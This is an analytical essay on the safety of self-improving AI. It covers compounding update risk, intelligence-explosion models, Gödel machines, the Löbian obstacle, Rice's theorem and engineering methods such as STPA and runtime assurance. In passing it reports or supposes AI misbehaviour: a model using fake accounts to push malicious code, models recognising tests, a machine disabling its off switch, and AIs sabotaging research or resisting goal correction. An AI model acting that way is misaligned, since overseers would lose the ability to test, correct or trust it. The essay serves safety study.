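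These experiments show that such inheritance is possible, but not how common it is. The researchers had tried several other flaws and found most less promising, including a hidden back door that the agents usually treated as a quirk of one task. Every task in the poisoned benchmark pushed toward the same flaw, and nobody yet knows whether a few bad tasks among hundreds would have the same effect.

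### A thousand updates

Suppose each update preserves some safety property with probability 0.999, independently of the others. The probability that the property holds through *n* updates is then 0.999ⁿ, which is about 0.37 for 1,000 updates. A 95% chance of preserving it through 1,000 updates would require a failure rate of at most about one in 20,000 per update. Even 0.999 is demanding, because with 20 drafts a round and 5% of them unsafe, as above, the safety check would have to catch 99.9% of the unsafe drafts.

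The independence assumption matters as much as the 0.999. Suppose 99 updaters in 100 never damage the property and the other one damages it in a tenth of its updates. If the updater is picked at random, the risk on the first update is still one in 1,000, but the property has about a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 updates, because the risk lies in the choice of updater. If instead each change weakens the protection against the next, so that the risk rises steadily from 0.001 to 0.005 over the 1,000 updates, the chance of survival is about 5%. The formula also leaves out repair. If each update after a loss has a one in ten chance of restoring the property, the system will have it about 99% of the time in the long run, although it will probably have lost it at least once.

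Experiments without an attacker suggest that real updates are far from independent. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store lessons from harmless web and household tasks in memory, then tested whether the agents would carry out harmful requests. All seven models became less safe, though their weights never changed. The share of harmful web requests that succeeded rose from 37% to 51% with GPT-4o and from 17% to 22% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. To check whether longer prompts caused the increase, the researchers replaced the stored lessons with extra instructions of the same length, and the figures fell back to 38% and 17%.

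Zhao and colleagues attribute the decline to the lessons themselves, which describe how to get things done and almost never when to refuse, so an agent that has just read three of them is more inclined to act. Storing refusals as well reduced the harm, but the agents began to refuse harmless requests.

Most of the damage in the household tests came early. Failure rates then levelled off but did not return to their starting levels, and runs of more than 800 steps showed a further decline. This pattern does not fit the assumption that each update carries the same risk, and testing only at the end of a run would not reveal it.

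Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found a more gradual decline in safety in models that set themselves coding problems and trained on the solutions. Safety fell steadily over 200 steps, measured every ten steps. In another of their tests, a coding agent wrote down strategies from its past work for three rounds. Its refusal rate for requests to write harmful code fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, an average relative loss of about 18% per round. These properties are also matters of degree, since an agent can refuse some harmful requests and accept others. The survival formula fits a yes-or-no property better, such as whether a particular bad instruction is still in the code.

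### How much AI research AI now does

AI companies are running a much larger improvement loop. According to Anthropic figures reported by Chan and colleagues, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26% in August. AI's share of the company's approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to more than 80% in May 2026. OpenAI and Google also report using AI in almost every part of their research.

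The length of the tasks that AI can complete has also grown quickly, doubling about every three months since 2024 by METR's measure. If that continued, by mid-2028 AI would be able to do research projects that take a person several months. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish in hours or days.

If AI did 26% of the research work instantly and the same staff did the rest at their old speed, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74 ≈ 1.35). At 90% it would go ten times as fast, and at 99% a hundred times. Most of the acceleration would therefore come near the end, as AI took over the last human tasks, so present speed is a poor guide to what full automation would bring.

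### The argument for runaway acceleration

Good's intelligence explosion now has a mathematical version. Let *A* be the quality of AI software and *E* the amount of research labour. Chan and colleagues use a standard model from economics:

d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*β*) *E*^*λ*

Here *λ* measures how much extra researchers help, allowing for duplicated effort, and *β* measures how much harder new ideas get to find. While people do the research, *E* grows slowly. If AI does all of it, *E* becomes proportional to *A*, because better software lets the same computers run more or better AI researchers. Relative growth, which is d*A*/d*t* divided by *A*, is then proportional to *A*^(*λ*−*β*). It speeds up if *λ* is larger than *β*, that is, if the "returns to research effort", *r* = *λ*/*β*, are above 1. If *r* is below 1, it slows down however many AI researchers there are.

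Estimates from three areas of AI research put *r* between 1.2 and 1.9. Averaging them gives *λ* = 1.40 and *β* = 1.01, so each doubling of *A* takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times faster than at the start. With *r* = 0.8 and the same *β*, nine doublings would take more than six years, and progress would slow to less than a third of its starting speed.

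We can't yet tell from the evidence which of these outcomes to expect. The 90% ranges for the three areas are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, and only the last is entirely above 1. The data also come from years when companies were buying far more computing power, which may have made researchers look more productive than they would be with a fixed supply. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them would raise *r*.

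The size of the workforce is easier to estimate. OpenAI's computers can generate about ten trillion tokens, or pieces of text, in a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 tokens on a task that would take a researcher a working day. That is equivalent to 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, if expert-level systems need no more computing power to run than today's do.

Four frictions could slow this down or stop it. The first is diminishing returns, which *r* measures. The second is the need for computing power for experiments and data for training. If the experiments have to grow as fast as the largest training runs, the limited evidence suggests that software improvements alone could not cause an explosion. Data is less of a constraint in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check a model's attempts, than in biology, where checking may require a slow and expensive experiment.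 The third friction is tasks that resist automation, and the 1.35 calculation above shows how much they can matter. The fourth is that some steps take time whoever does them. For example, a large training run can last three months or more.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this last friction changes the shape of the growth curve. In the model above, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many fit into 19 months. Ord doubts that anyone in the field literally expects this, and infers that something the model omits must take over first. The missing quantity is the generation time, which is how long it takes for one system to help build the next. Capability can't become infinite by a particular date unless the generation time shrinks toward zero, however big each improvement is. Growth can also be faster than exponential and still stay finite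 at every date, as when d*A*/d*t* = *A* log *A*.

Suppose each generation takes at least three months and doubles *A* once. The first two doublings still take 4.5 and 3.4 months, but each later one takes 3, so nine doublings take 29 months instead of 17. From the third doubling on, *A* grows 16-fold a year, compared with about sixfold at the start. A minimum generation time would prevent the most extreme outcome but still leave people with much less time to check each successor. Companies may also get around this limit by improving the same model repeatedly after its main training.

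Chan and colleagues conclude that AI's contribution has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but is probably getting closer, which is a reasonable reading of weak evidence. Preparing is worthwhile even if *r* is not above 1, because a few years of fast but not explosive progress would also strain human review, which already covers very little of what agents do.

### Who is the "self"?

A common objection is that nothing in these companies improves *itself*. People choose the research problems, buy the chips, set the tests and decide what to release, while investors and customers pay for the work. Chen and colleagues found that people still audit the results in nearly all the work they surveyed, and that choosing which problems matter remains a bottleneck. Even the hyperagents worked on tasks that researchers had picked, using a language model that another company had trained.

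Ord avoids the objection by defining recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where people do almost all of the work. But that definition also covers the chip industry, where engineers have long used computers to design better computers, and the industry has remained under human control. We can therefore infer little about danger from the label unless we also know which steps people still perform.

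The objection is strongest against the acceleration argument, because research labour is proportional to *A* only if AI can do everything, and any essential step left to people limits the speed of the whole loop. The objection is a weaker reason to feel safe. A person can be part of a loop without controlling it, for example by approving changes they don't understand, and companies have a commercial reason to remove whichever human step is slowest.

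Which step engineers hand over to the system first also matters. An engineer who stops writing code but still sets the tests keeps most of their influence over what the system becomes, while one who still writes code but lets the system choose its own tests gives up most of that influence. Anthropic's 26% figure measures only the work handed over, not the influence.

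## Whether safety can be proved across self-modification

Self-improving agents keep a change if it scores well on a test, but a faulty change can pass the test or even score higher because of its fault. A stricter system would accept a change only after proving it safe. A proof covers every case its assumptions allow, including cases that a test's designers didn't think of. If the assumptions were true and every version followed the same rule, the chance of losing a safety property would stay at zero however many updates the system made.

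### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, worked this idea out in its purest form. The machine starts with two programs. One deals with the outside world, perhaps badly, and the other searches for proofs. The search works from axioms that describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own initial code and a utility function, which is a formula for how well the machine does over its remaining life. It tries out candidate rewrites until it finds one for which it can prove that

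utility of switching to the new code now > utility of carrying on with the old code

The machine then runs the new code, which may replace everything, including the proof searcher.

A machine that keeps its old code also keeps searching for rewrites. Suppose today's candidate is worth 110, and by tomorrow the search would find one worth 130, though the delay would lose 1. Keeping the old code is then worth 129, so the inequality is false for today's candidate and a machine with true axioms can't prove it. In Schmidhuber's theorem, every rewrite the machine makes is therefore "globally optimal", meaning that the machine does better by switching than by waiting for anything else the search would produce. The proof must also account for all the later rewrites that the first one leads to.

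This guarantee has limits. A machine that never finds a proof never changes, and may stay as bad as it was at the start. It also has to ignore any improvement whose value it can't prove. The theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, meaning that they never lead to both a statement and its opposite, but the axioms also have to be true. Consistent axioms that leave out the risk of overheating could support a valid proof in favour of a rewrite that destroys the processor by overheating it.

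The theorem also measures improvement only by the machine's utility function, whether or not the result is good for people. If a thermostat's utility function counts only gas use and the hallway temperature, a Gödel machine could prove that letting the bedrooms go cold is an improvement by that function. Schmidhuber's standard example of a utility function adds up rewards until the end of the machine's life, and he notes that the machine may act to prolong that life. Unless the function gives some value to human correction, a proof that disabling the off switch brings more reward would justify disabling it. In an interview for *The Problem of Self-Referential Reasoning in Self-Improving AI* (Creighton, 2019), Ramana Kumar, a safety researcher at DeepMind, made the general point that people can define "safe" only by reference to the values of a system's users and others it is meant to benefit.

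Practical systems named after Gödel, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, use tests instead of proofs. Wang, Piękos and colleagues found in *Huxley-Gödel Machine* that a coding agent's own test score does not reliably predict how well its descendants will do, so they judge an agent by its descendants' scores. This method uses tests to estimate the long-run value that a Gödel machine would have to prove.

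### The Löbian obstacle

Schmidhuber's machine has to prove something about successors whose decisions it can't foresee. Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares studied this problem at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises their argument that a self-improving agent can reason about a smarter successor only in abstract terms, because an agent that could predict the successor's actions in detail would already be as smart. They call this the Vingean principle.

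Take an agent A that acts only when it has proved, in a formal theory *T*, that the action is safe. A wants to build a faster agent B that follows the same rule. It doesn't know what B will do, but it can try to reason like this:

1. B will do *b* only if *T* proves that *b* is safe.
2. If *T* proves that *b* is safe, then *b* is safe.
3. So whatever B does is safe.

A can confirm step 1 by reading B's code, but it has to prove step 2 inside *T*, without knowing which action *b* will be. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 that prevents such a proof, even though step 2 seems obvious because A relies on *T* for its own actions.

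The notation □*S* stands for "*T* proves *S*". Löb's theorem is that if *T* proves □*S* → *S*, then *T* proves *S*. The proof uses a sentence *L* that amounts to "if *T* proves this sentence, then *S*". Logicians can construct such a sentence in any theory that includes ordinary arithmetic.

1. Suppose *T* proves *L*. Then *T* proves □*L* → *S*, because that is what *L* means. *T* also proves □*L*, because it can check the proof of *L*. Together these give *S*.
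2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1 itself, so *T* proves □*L* → □*S*.
3. If *T* also proves □*S* → *S*, it can combine the two and prove □*L* → *S*.
4. But that is just *L*, so *T* proves *L*. By step 1, *T* proves *S*.

Now let *S* be "burning down the house is safe". If A could prove in *T* that any proof of *S* in *T* would be correct, *T* would prove *S*. If *T* is reliable, A can therefore establish in advance that B's proofs would be correct only for conclusions that A can already prove individually in *T*. A would have to do all of B's thinking before building B, and would gain nothing from B's speed.

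There may be nothing wrong with B, which follows the same rule as A. A can check any finished proof that B shows it and accept the result. The obstacle arises only when A tries to approve all of B's future proofs at once.

### Ways around it and what they cost

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff set out the problem in their 2013 paper *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle*. An agent's properties "tile" if they repeat from each version to the next, as tiles repeat across a floor.

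One way around the obstacle is to give each successor a weaker theory. Let *T*₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let *T*₁ be *T*₀ plus the assumption that whatever *T*₀ proves is true, and so on. An agent that uses *T*₁₀ can approve a successor that uses *T*₉, and Löb's theorem doesn't interfere because no theory has to prove its own soundness. But each successor can prove less than its predecessor, and the sequence ends after ten successors, or after a thousand if it starts at *T*₁₀₀₀.

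An endless sequence of theories, each of which justifies trust in the next, would never run out, but it may lead agents to trust their successors too much. Fallenstein and Soares (2014) show this in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* with what they call the procrastination paradox. Suppose an agent must make sure that a button gets pressed on some day, no matter which. Today's version knows that tomorrow's version will act only on a proof that the button eventually gets pressed. Since today's version believes whatever tomorrow's version proves, it concludes that the button will get pressed and leaves it alone. Every later version reasons the same way, so the button never gets pressed, even though each version has a proof that it will be.

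Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also describe a compromise that Fallenstein devised. The theory includes a number κ with no specified value. When a successor proves something about κ, the agent may believe it about κ − 1, as long as κ is above zero. Every version can then use the same theory, and the countdown prevents endless delay, but the agent's guarantees cover an unspecified number of steps instead of all time.

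Other researchers use probabilities instead of formal proof, because Löb's theorem doesn't apply to them in the same way. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) ask whether an agent that maximizes expected utility would ever strictly prefer to modify itself. It would not if it chooses its response to every possible situation in one enormous calculation, and if its results depend only on what it does and not on how it thinks. But such an agent has no successor to trust, because it has already made every decision.

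An agent that makes each decision as it comes is more realistic, but it can fail to cooperate with itself. Suppose it must press either a red or a green button, twice, and its memory of the first press is erased before the second. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing otherwise. If it thinks the other press is red with probability *q*, the expected value in dollars is 5*q* for pressing red and 10(1 − *q*) for pressing green. It therefore presses red whenever *q* is above 2/3. Pressing green both times would pay twice as much as pressing red both times, so the agent has a good reason to rewrite itself.

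Demski and colleagues exclude such cases by assumption and then prove that the agent has no reason to modify itself. They also assume that each modification changes only one response and can't force another modification. The agent must know how good its later choice will be before it knows what the choice is, which they compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have picked it. Their results, which they call mathematical sketches, remove the logical obstacle, but much of the trust now comes from the assumptions. The theorem also doesn't settle ties, so an agent indifferent between keeping a safeguard and removing it might do either.

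None of this work yet applies to the AI systems that companies train. Fallenstein and Soares thought it unlikely that real agents would base everything they do on formal proofs, and used proofs because they were the best available model of abstract reasoning. Engineers can also put a checker outside the system and bar the system from changing it, so that no version has to prove that its own logic is sound. The theory mostly leaves this option out.

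### Rice's theorem

A more sweeping argument is that no checker can do the job, inside the system or outside it. Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues made this case in 2021 in *Superintelligence Cannot Be Contained*. In simplified form, it runs:

1. Whether a program harms people depends on what the program does, not on how its author wrote it.
2. A superintelligent AI could run any program that a computer can run, so a procedure for checking it has to work on every program.
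3. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the program ever finishes. Turing proved this in 1936.
4. A perfect harm checker would be such a procedure. Given any program *Q*, write a new program that runs *Q* in isolation and then, if *Q* finishes, does something harmful. The new program is harmful exactly when *Q* finishes.
5. So a perfect harm checker is impossible.

Step 4 is an instance of Rice's theorem, which Henry Rice published in 1953. The theorem covers every property that depends only on what a program computes and that some programs have and others lack. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether it has such a property.

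The mathematics in steps 3 to 5 is sound. Step 2 is doubtful, because engineers don't have to check every program a machine could run. With enough memory, the computer in a lift could run any program, but engineers only need to check the software they install. Their task becomes as hard as step 2 implies only if they let the system install any software.

Step 5 also rules out less than the paper's title suggests. It rules out only a checker that always gives an answer and is never wrong. A checker that is allowed to answer "not proved" can avoid ever approving a harmful program, but it will also reject some safe ones. A self-improving system that uses such a checker will therefore miss some improvements.

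*A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (Amin, 2026) describes a working interpreter (a program that runs other programs) that can change its own rules while it runs. Each change must come with a proof that programs which worked before will still give the same results. The proof checker Lean verifies this proof before the change takes effect.

In this interpreter's language, (+ 1 2) means 1 + 2. The checker accepted a change that lets a number take the place of the plus sign and act as multiplication, so (2 3 4) gives 24 while (+ 1 2) still gives 3. The checker rejects a change that would double every numerical result, because no valid proof for it exists. A language model can write both the change and the proof, and nobody has to trust the model, because the checker rejects invalid proofs. The guarantee holds across any number of updates, since each version preserves what the one before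 it did.

The interpreter can even change the conditions for accepting changes, but only through another check one level up, and Lean itself stays fixed. The checks preserve the behaviour of old programs, but this does not ensure safety, because if the original interpreter could delete somebody's files, every successor could too.

Schmidhuber answers Rice's theorem by noting that it concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a real machine meets a limited number of events in a limited life. This is correct, but even a finite machine can have too many states to check one by one. One kilobyte of memory has 2⁸¹⁹² states, or about 10²⁴⁶⁶. Proofs are practical when a system has enough structure for one argument to cover a vast number of states, as with the adaptive controller whose gain had to stay between 3 and 12.

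People can also limit a program without predicting what it will do. No general method can tell whether any given program will finish, but anyone with access to the power supply can stop it after a minute. The safety filter for learning controllers works on the same principle.

Even so, nobody can build a universal checker that determines whether any given trained AI model is safe. The reply about verifiable programs also fits trained models poorly, since they consist of billions of numbers that nobody chose individually. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out proving that a particular model is safe, but nobody knows how to state "this model will not harm people" precisely enough to prove it. For now, engineers can more realistically prove things about the software around a model, such as its permissions and the program that installs updates.

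### Yampolskiy's wider case

Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, concludes that people cannot fully control advanced AI. He bases this on Rice's theorem and other limits on how well people can predict, understand and verify such systems. In one of his arguments, an AI that carries out every order literally receives the order "Disobey!" and violates it whether it obeys or disobeys.

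This contradiction is real but harmless. A car can't turn left and right at the same time either, yet its driver still controls it. Much of the argument depends on the word "fully", but human control in the sense used here doesn't have to be perfect. Yampolskiy's other limits mostly concern perfect performance in every case, and even several of them together don't show that control will fail in the cases people care about.

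Yampolskiy is more persuasive about the trade-off between obedience and good judgement. If a passenger on a motorway tells a self-driving car to stop, a system that follows the order literally brakes in the fast lane, while a more sensible one looks for a safe place first. A third might guess that the passenger needs a toilet and drive on to a service station. Each step makes the car more useful but leaves more of the decision to it. Yampolskiy also points out that nobody has shown advanced AI to be controllable, and argues that the people who want to build it should have to show this, which is reasonable whatever one thinks of the impossibility results.

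### Would an AI refuse to improve itself?

If people can't be sure that a more capable AI will share their goals, an AI may face the same problem with its successors. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans, 2018) models this problem in an economy where the strong take what they want from the weak. The model includes an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips. The AI could make far more of them if it seized everyone's resources, but it starts with no power to do so.

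Gans assumes that an AI can improve itself only by switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires a specialist in gaining power. If an AI built to make paperclips switched on such a specialist, the specialist would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would put all available resources into becoming even stronger. The paperclip AI would end up with no paperclips, so it never switches the specialist on. It does switch on research specialists, because they can't take its resources.

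Salib (2024), in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, considers Gans's assumptions too strong and tries to do without them. Suppose an AI was rewarded in training for making paperclips and came to care about bending metal, which usually coincided with the reward. It then trains a more capable successor on the same reward. The successor discovers that casting paperclips is quicker and comes to care about casting. It earns more reward than the first AI, but it is also a stronger rival for the metal. Even exact copies can be rivals, if each cares only about the metal it bends itself. Salib writes about what AIs want and fear, but says these words can be metaphors for how a goal-directed system would act.

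Salib argues that an AI's behaviour depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the risk from a successor, and making a successor share its goals. He thinks recognising the risk is the easiest, because most people can follow the argument but few can advance AI research. Making a successor share one's goals is the hardest, and nobody has managed it. An AI at about human level would therefore see the danger before it could remove it, and would wait to improve itself. Salib predicts that progress would level off at this point, at least if the decision were left to AIs.

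Gans's first assumption already looks weak. The self-modifying agents that researchers have built edit their own code directly and don't need to switch on a separate specialist. Gans leaves open whether a single AI could change itself and stay committed to its original goals, and he accepts that the danger returns if it could.

Both arguments also depend on how the AI weighs a gamble. Let carrying on unchanged be worth 1 to it, let a loyal successor be worth *G*, and let a disloyal one be worth nothing. If the successor is loyal with probability *p*, the AI does better on average by building it whenever

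*pG* > 1

In Gans's model *p* is zero, so the AI never builds a successor. If *G* is 1,000, a 0.2% chance of loyalty is enough for it to build one. An AI that expects people to replace it soon has even less to lose, because continuing without a successor is then worth less than 1. Salib mentions replacement as a reason for an AI to obstruct human research, but it could equally be a reason to build a successor while there is time. The AI would not build one if it were very cautious, or if it wanted something modest that it could already get.

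Salib's premise about successors has some support, since the agents that stored lessons from harmless tasks became less safe without anyone intending it. His premise about motives is harder to apply at present, because he is writing about AIs that improve themselves for their own ends, whereas models now do this work under companies' direction. He says that his argument doesn't cover tools that people use to improve AI if those tools have no awareness of their own goals. According to Salib, GPT-4 could already explain the risk from a misaligned successor. Later models nevertheless do much of the research at the companies that make them, so being able to describe the danger has evidently not been enough to make models stop.

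The argument also depends on AIs coordinating to hold back from self-improvement, since any that went ahead could overtake the rest. Salib suggests that they might coordinate better than people do, because there would be few of them at first and they might be able to read one another's code. But reading a rival's intentions from its code would require solving much of the problem that makes successors dangerous.

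If AIs did avoid improving themselves, human control would not necessarily be safer. Salib suggests such AIs might also stop people from building better models, for example by corrupting data or adding bugs to researchers' code. And an AI that avoids building a successor because its goals might change has the same reason to resist when people try to correct those goals.

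## What existing safety engineering can and cannot supply

Nobody has proved that airliners are safe, but very few of the more than four billion passengers they carry each year die in crashes. Engineers achieve this by looking for ways a design could cause harm, making each less likely, and testing the result. Their methods rest on four assumptions, and complexity, adaptation and self-improvement each undermine at least one of them.

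| Assumption | What breaks it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The design stays fixed between assessments | Self-improvement and, less severely, adaptation | An agent installs a successor overnight |
| Engineers can list the ways the system could fail | Complexity, and self-improvement that adds new parts | Agents that should be isolated find a way to divide up work |
| Past failure rates predict future ones | All three | A controller's gain drifts for 24 minutes before the machine becomes unstable |
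| The system doesn't respond to being tested | Adaptation and self-improvement | An updater learns what the evaluator rewards |

Adaptation weakens the first assumption less because the rule for changing the settings stays fixed. Complexity affects the third because a part with a steady record can become dangerous when something around it changes.

Even a fixed machine can violate the fourth assumption. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests, partly from the position of the steering wheel, and to run more cleanly during them. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Volkswagen's engineers did this on purpose, but an evaluator that keeps whatever passes its test can produce a similar result without anyone intending it.

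AI developers already have trouble telling whether a model behaves well in a test because it was trained better or because it could tell it was being tested. In a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic disagree about which explanation accounts for the improvement.

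### Fault trees and failure tables

A fault tree starts with a harm and works back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers at Bell Laboratories devised the method in the early 1960s for the launch system of the Minuteman missile. In the hospital described earlier, where an AI service checks drug doses, a patient gets a wrong dose only if the service approves it and the pharmacist then misses the mistake. If the service approves a wrong dose once in 1,000 prescriptions, and the pharmacist misses one in 100 of these, the chance of harm per prescription is

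0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000.

Now suppose an update halves the service's error rate and also makes its explanations more convincing. The pharmacist comes to trust it and misses one mistake in ten. The chance of harm is now 0.0005 × 0.1 = 0.00005, so the more accurate service causes five times as many wrong doses as before. A test of the service alone would have shown an improvement. The fault tree's structure is still correct, but its figure for the pharmacist is out of date, and the engineers had no obvious reason to check that figure because the update changed only the service.

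In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers list each component, the ways it can fail and what would follow. They often score each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection, then multiply the scores to decide what to fix first. This works well for a pump, which can leak, seize up or fail to start, but badly for a trained model, because nobody can say what each of its billions of weights does or how it might fail. An agent that writes its own tools also keeps adding components that the analysis would have to cover. And since FMEA considers one failure at a time, it tends to miss the combinations of failures behind Perrow's normal accidents.

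Sienicki and Sienicki call their study of AI catastrophe a failure-mode analysis, but they state that they did not do a standard FMEA or score the likelihood of failures. This was sensible because they had no data to calculate the scores, but without scores the method can't rank the dangers.

### STPA for a system that drafts its own updates

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues that many accidents happen when every component is working as specified. Her method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), looks for unsafe commands instead of broken parts. The 2018 handbook by Leveson and John Thomas divides it into four steps. They are applied below to the hospital's service, assuming that it drafts its own updates and a safety engineer approves or rejects them.

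1. *Define the losses and hazards.* The losses are harm to patients and cancelled operations. One hazard is that the hospital runs a version that approves dangerous doses. Another is that it runs a version that staff can't replace in time.

2. *Draw the control structure.* The hospital's managers set policy for the safety engineer. The engineer approves, rejects or reverses updates, and an installer puts them into the service, which advises the pharmacists. Information flows back up through test results, incident reports and the notes that come with each update. The drawing reveals that the service writes the notes, so the engineer depends for information on the system they are meant to control.

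3. *Find the unsafe control actions.* STPA considers four ways in which a command can be unsafe:

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not giving a command that is needed | The engineer leaves a correction for a known dosing error in the queue |
| Giving a command that causes a hazard | The engineer approves an update that stops recording the warnings nurses override |
| Giving it too early, too late or in the wrong order | The engineer approves two updates before anyone has tested them together |
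| Stopping too soon or continuing too long | The engineer ends a trial run after a week, but the fault appears only when the hospital is full |

4. *Work out why each might happen.* The engineer might approve the bad update because its notes don't mention the warnings, because the service chose the tests, or because 60 updates arrived that day. An earlier update might also have removed the warnings from the engineer's screen.

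The hospital can turn these explanations into requirements. Someone other than the service must describe each change, the service must not choose all of its own tests, and the queue must stop growing when the engineer falls behind. The analysts didn't need failure rates or have to understand the model's weights, and they could have done all this before anyone built the service.

But the control structure shows only one version of the system. If an update connects the service directly to the machines that dispense drugs, it bypasses the pharmacist and the analysis no longer applies. The hospital could let updates change how the service checks doses, but require a new analysis for any update that adds a connection or changes somebody's role. This rule works only if the installer enforces it and the service can't modify the installer. STPA also doesn't estimate how likely its scenarios are,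 or show whether the analysts have thought of them all.

### How many tests are enough?

To estimate how likely a failure is, engineers usually run tests. If a system fails with probability *p* each time, it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in 1,000, engineers need enough clean trials that a system with *p* = 0.001 would have had at most a 5% chance of passing them all:

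0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives *n* = 2,995, or about 3,000. In general, the number of trials needed is about 3/*p*. If one trial fails, the engineers need about 4,740 trials in total to make the same claim.

Showing that a system is safe by testing it becomes impractical when failures have to be very rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that self-driving cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show they were at least as safe as American drivers. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures of an airliner's systems to occur less than about once per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, so aviation engineers rely heavily on analysis, backup systems and control of the design process.

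Each update resets the count of trials. If the hospital can run 500 realistic trials a day and the service installs a new version every day, no version gets more than 500 trials. Even with no failures, the hospital can claim only that today's version fails less than 0.6% of the time. A week without failures would show that the average failure rate of the seven versions was below about 0.09%, but six of them could be perfect and the other, possibly the one now running, could fail 0.6% of the time.

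Engineers can reuse earlier results if they can show that the new version behaves like the old one. Comparing the two versions on a random sample of cases doesn't reduce the number of trials, since it takes about 3,000 matching answers to show that they differ in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. These trials take less work, though, because a computer can compare two answers without anyone deciding which is right.

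Knowing what the update can affect reduces the testing needed much further. If it can change only the doses for children, who receive a tenth of prescriptions, 300 trials on children's prescriptions without a failure are enough to show that the update adds less than one failure in 1,000 prescriptions overall. Software engineers can often justify such a limit by keeping parts of a program separate. Retraining a neural network usually changes nearly all its weights, so its developers can't say which behaviour must have stayed the same.

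All these figures assume that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. If a model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 300 of the 3,000 trials provide information about its ordinary behaviour, and the bound rises from one in 1,000 to one in 100. Restoring the original bound would take 30,000 trials, and the testers would have to know how many tests the model recognised. If it recognised all of them, more trials wouldn't help.

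### A simple backup for a complex controller

Runtime assurance avoids some of this testing. In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha developed a design called Simplex, in which a complex controller normally runs the machine and a much simpler one can keep it safe. A monitor switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it. In a 2001 article, Sha gave the example of the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated flight controller has a backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

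Take a self-driving lorry with a learned driving program and a backup that only brakes. If the lorry is moving at speed *v*, the brakes slow it at a rate *b* and the switch takes *τ* seconds, the lorry needs a clear distance of

*vτ* + *v*²/(2*b*)

At 20 metres per second, with a braking deceleration of *b* = 5 m/s² and a half-second delay, the lorry needs 10 + 40 = 50 metres to stop. If its sensors can detect obstacles 60 metres ahead, the monitor can let the learned program drive until an obstacle is a little over 50 metres away.

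On ice, *b* might fall to 1 m/s², and the lorry would need 210 metres to stop. The backup would still work as designed, but the sensors would detect an obstacle too late for the lorry to stop in time. The monitor would have to keep the lorry to about 10 metres per second, so it would need information that the road is icy. The backup can therefore save the system only if the monitor measures the right things accurately and switches early enough, a safe state exists, the backup is powerful enough to reach it, and the complex controller cannot interfere with the monitor, the backup or the switch. The X-15 had a manual switch for its adaptive controller, but no monitor to operate it when the pilot was overloaded.

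Like the safety filter for learning controllers, the formula does not depend on the learned program, so the 50 metres would still be right if engineers replaced the program every hour. Tests of the brakes and the monitor also remain valid however often engineers update the program. This no longer holds if an update changes a quantity in the formula, for instance by letting the lorry pull a heavy trailer.

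The hospital could limit doses in the same way. A short program with a fixed table could refuse any dose above the maximum for the patient's age and weight, whichever version of the AI proposed it. The program would not catch a dose that is within the limit but wrong for that patient.

For AI agents that work with computers and people, engineers rarely have an equivalent of braking distance. Nobody knows how to measure how close a research agent is to doing serious harm, and some of its actions, such as sending a message, can't be stopped once started. The previous version is the natural backup for a bad update, but restoring it doesn't undo harm already done. Sha's design also needs a simple component, but an AI model used to monitor another isn't simple and may be just as hard to verify as the model it watches.

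### How the rules treat change

Regulators and standards bodies have dealt with changing systems for years, mostly by limiting the changes.

| Rules | Preferred approach | What happens after a change |
|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508 (industrial safety systems) | Avoid software that rearranges itself, except at the lowest level | Engineers analyse the impact and repeat the affected stages of development |
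| European aviation guidance | Train the model first, then freeze it | The maker seeks approval for the new version where the change affects safety |
| US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Approve a plan for specified changes | Changes within the plan need no new application |
| EU AI Act | Describe the planned changes in the first assessment | Unplanned changes that affect compliance need a new assessment |

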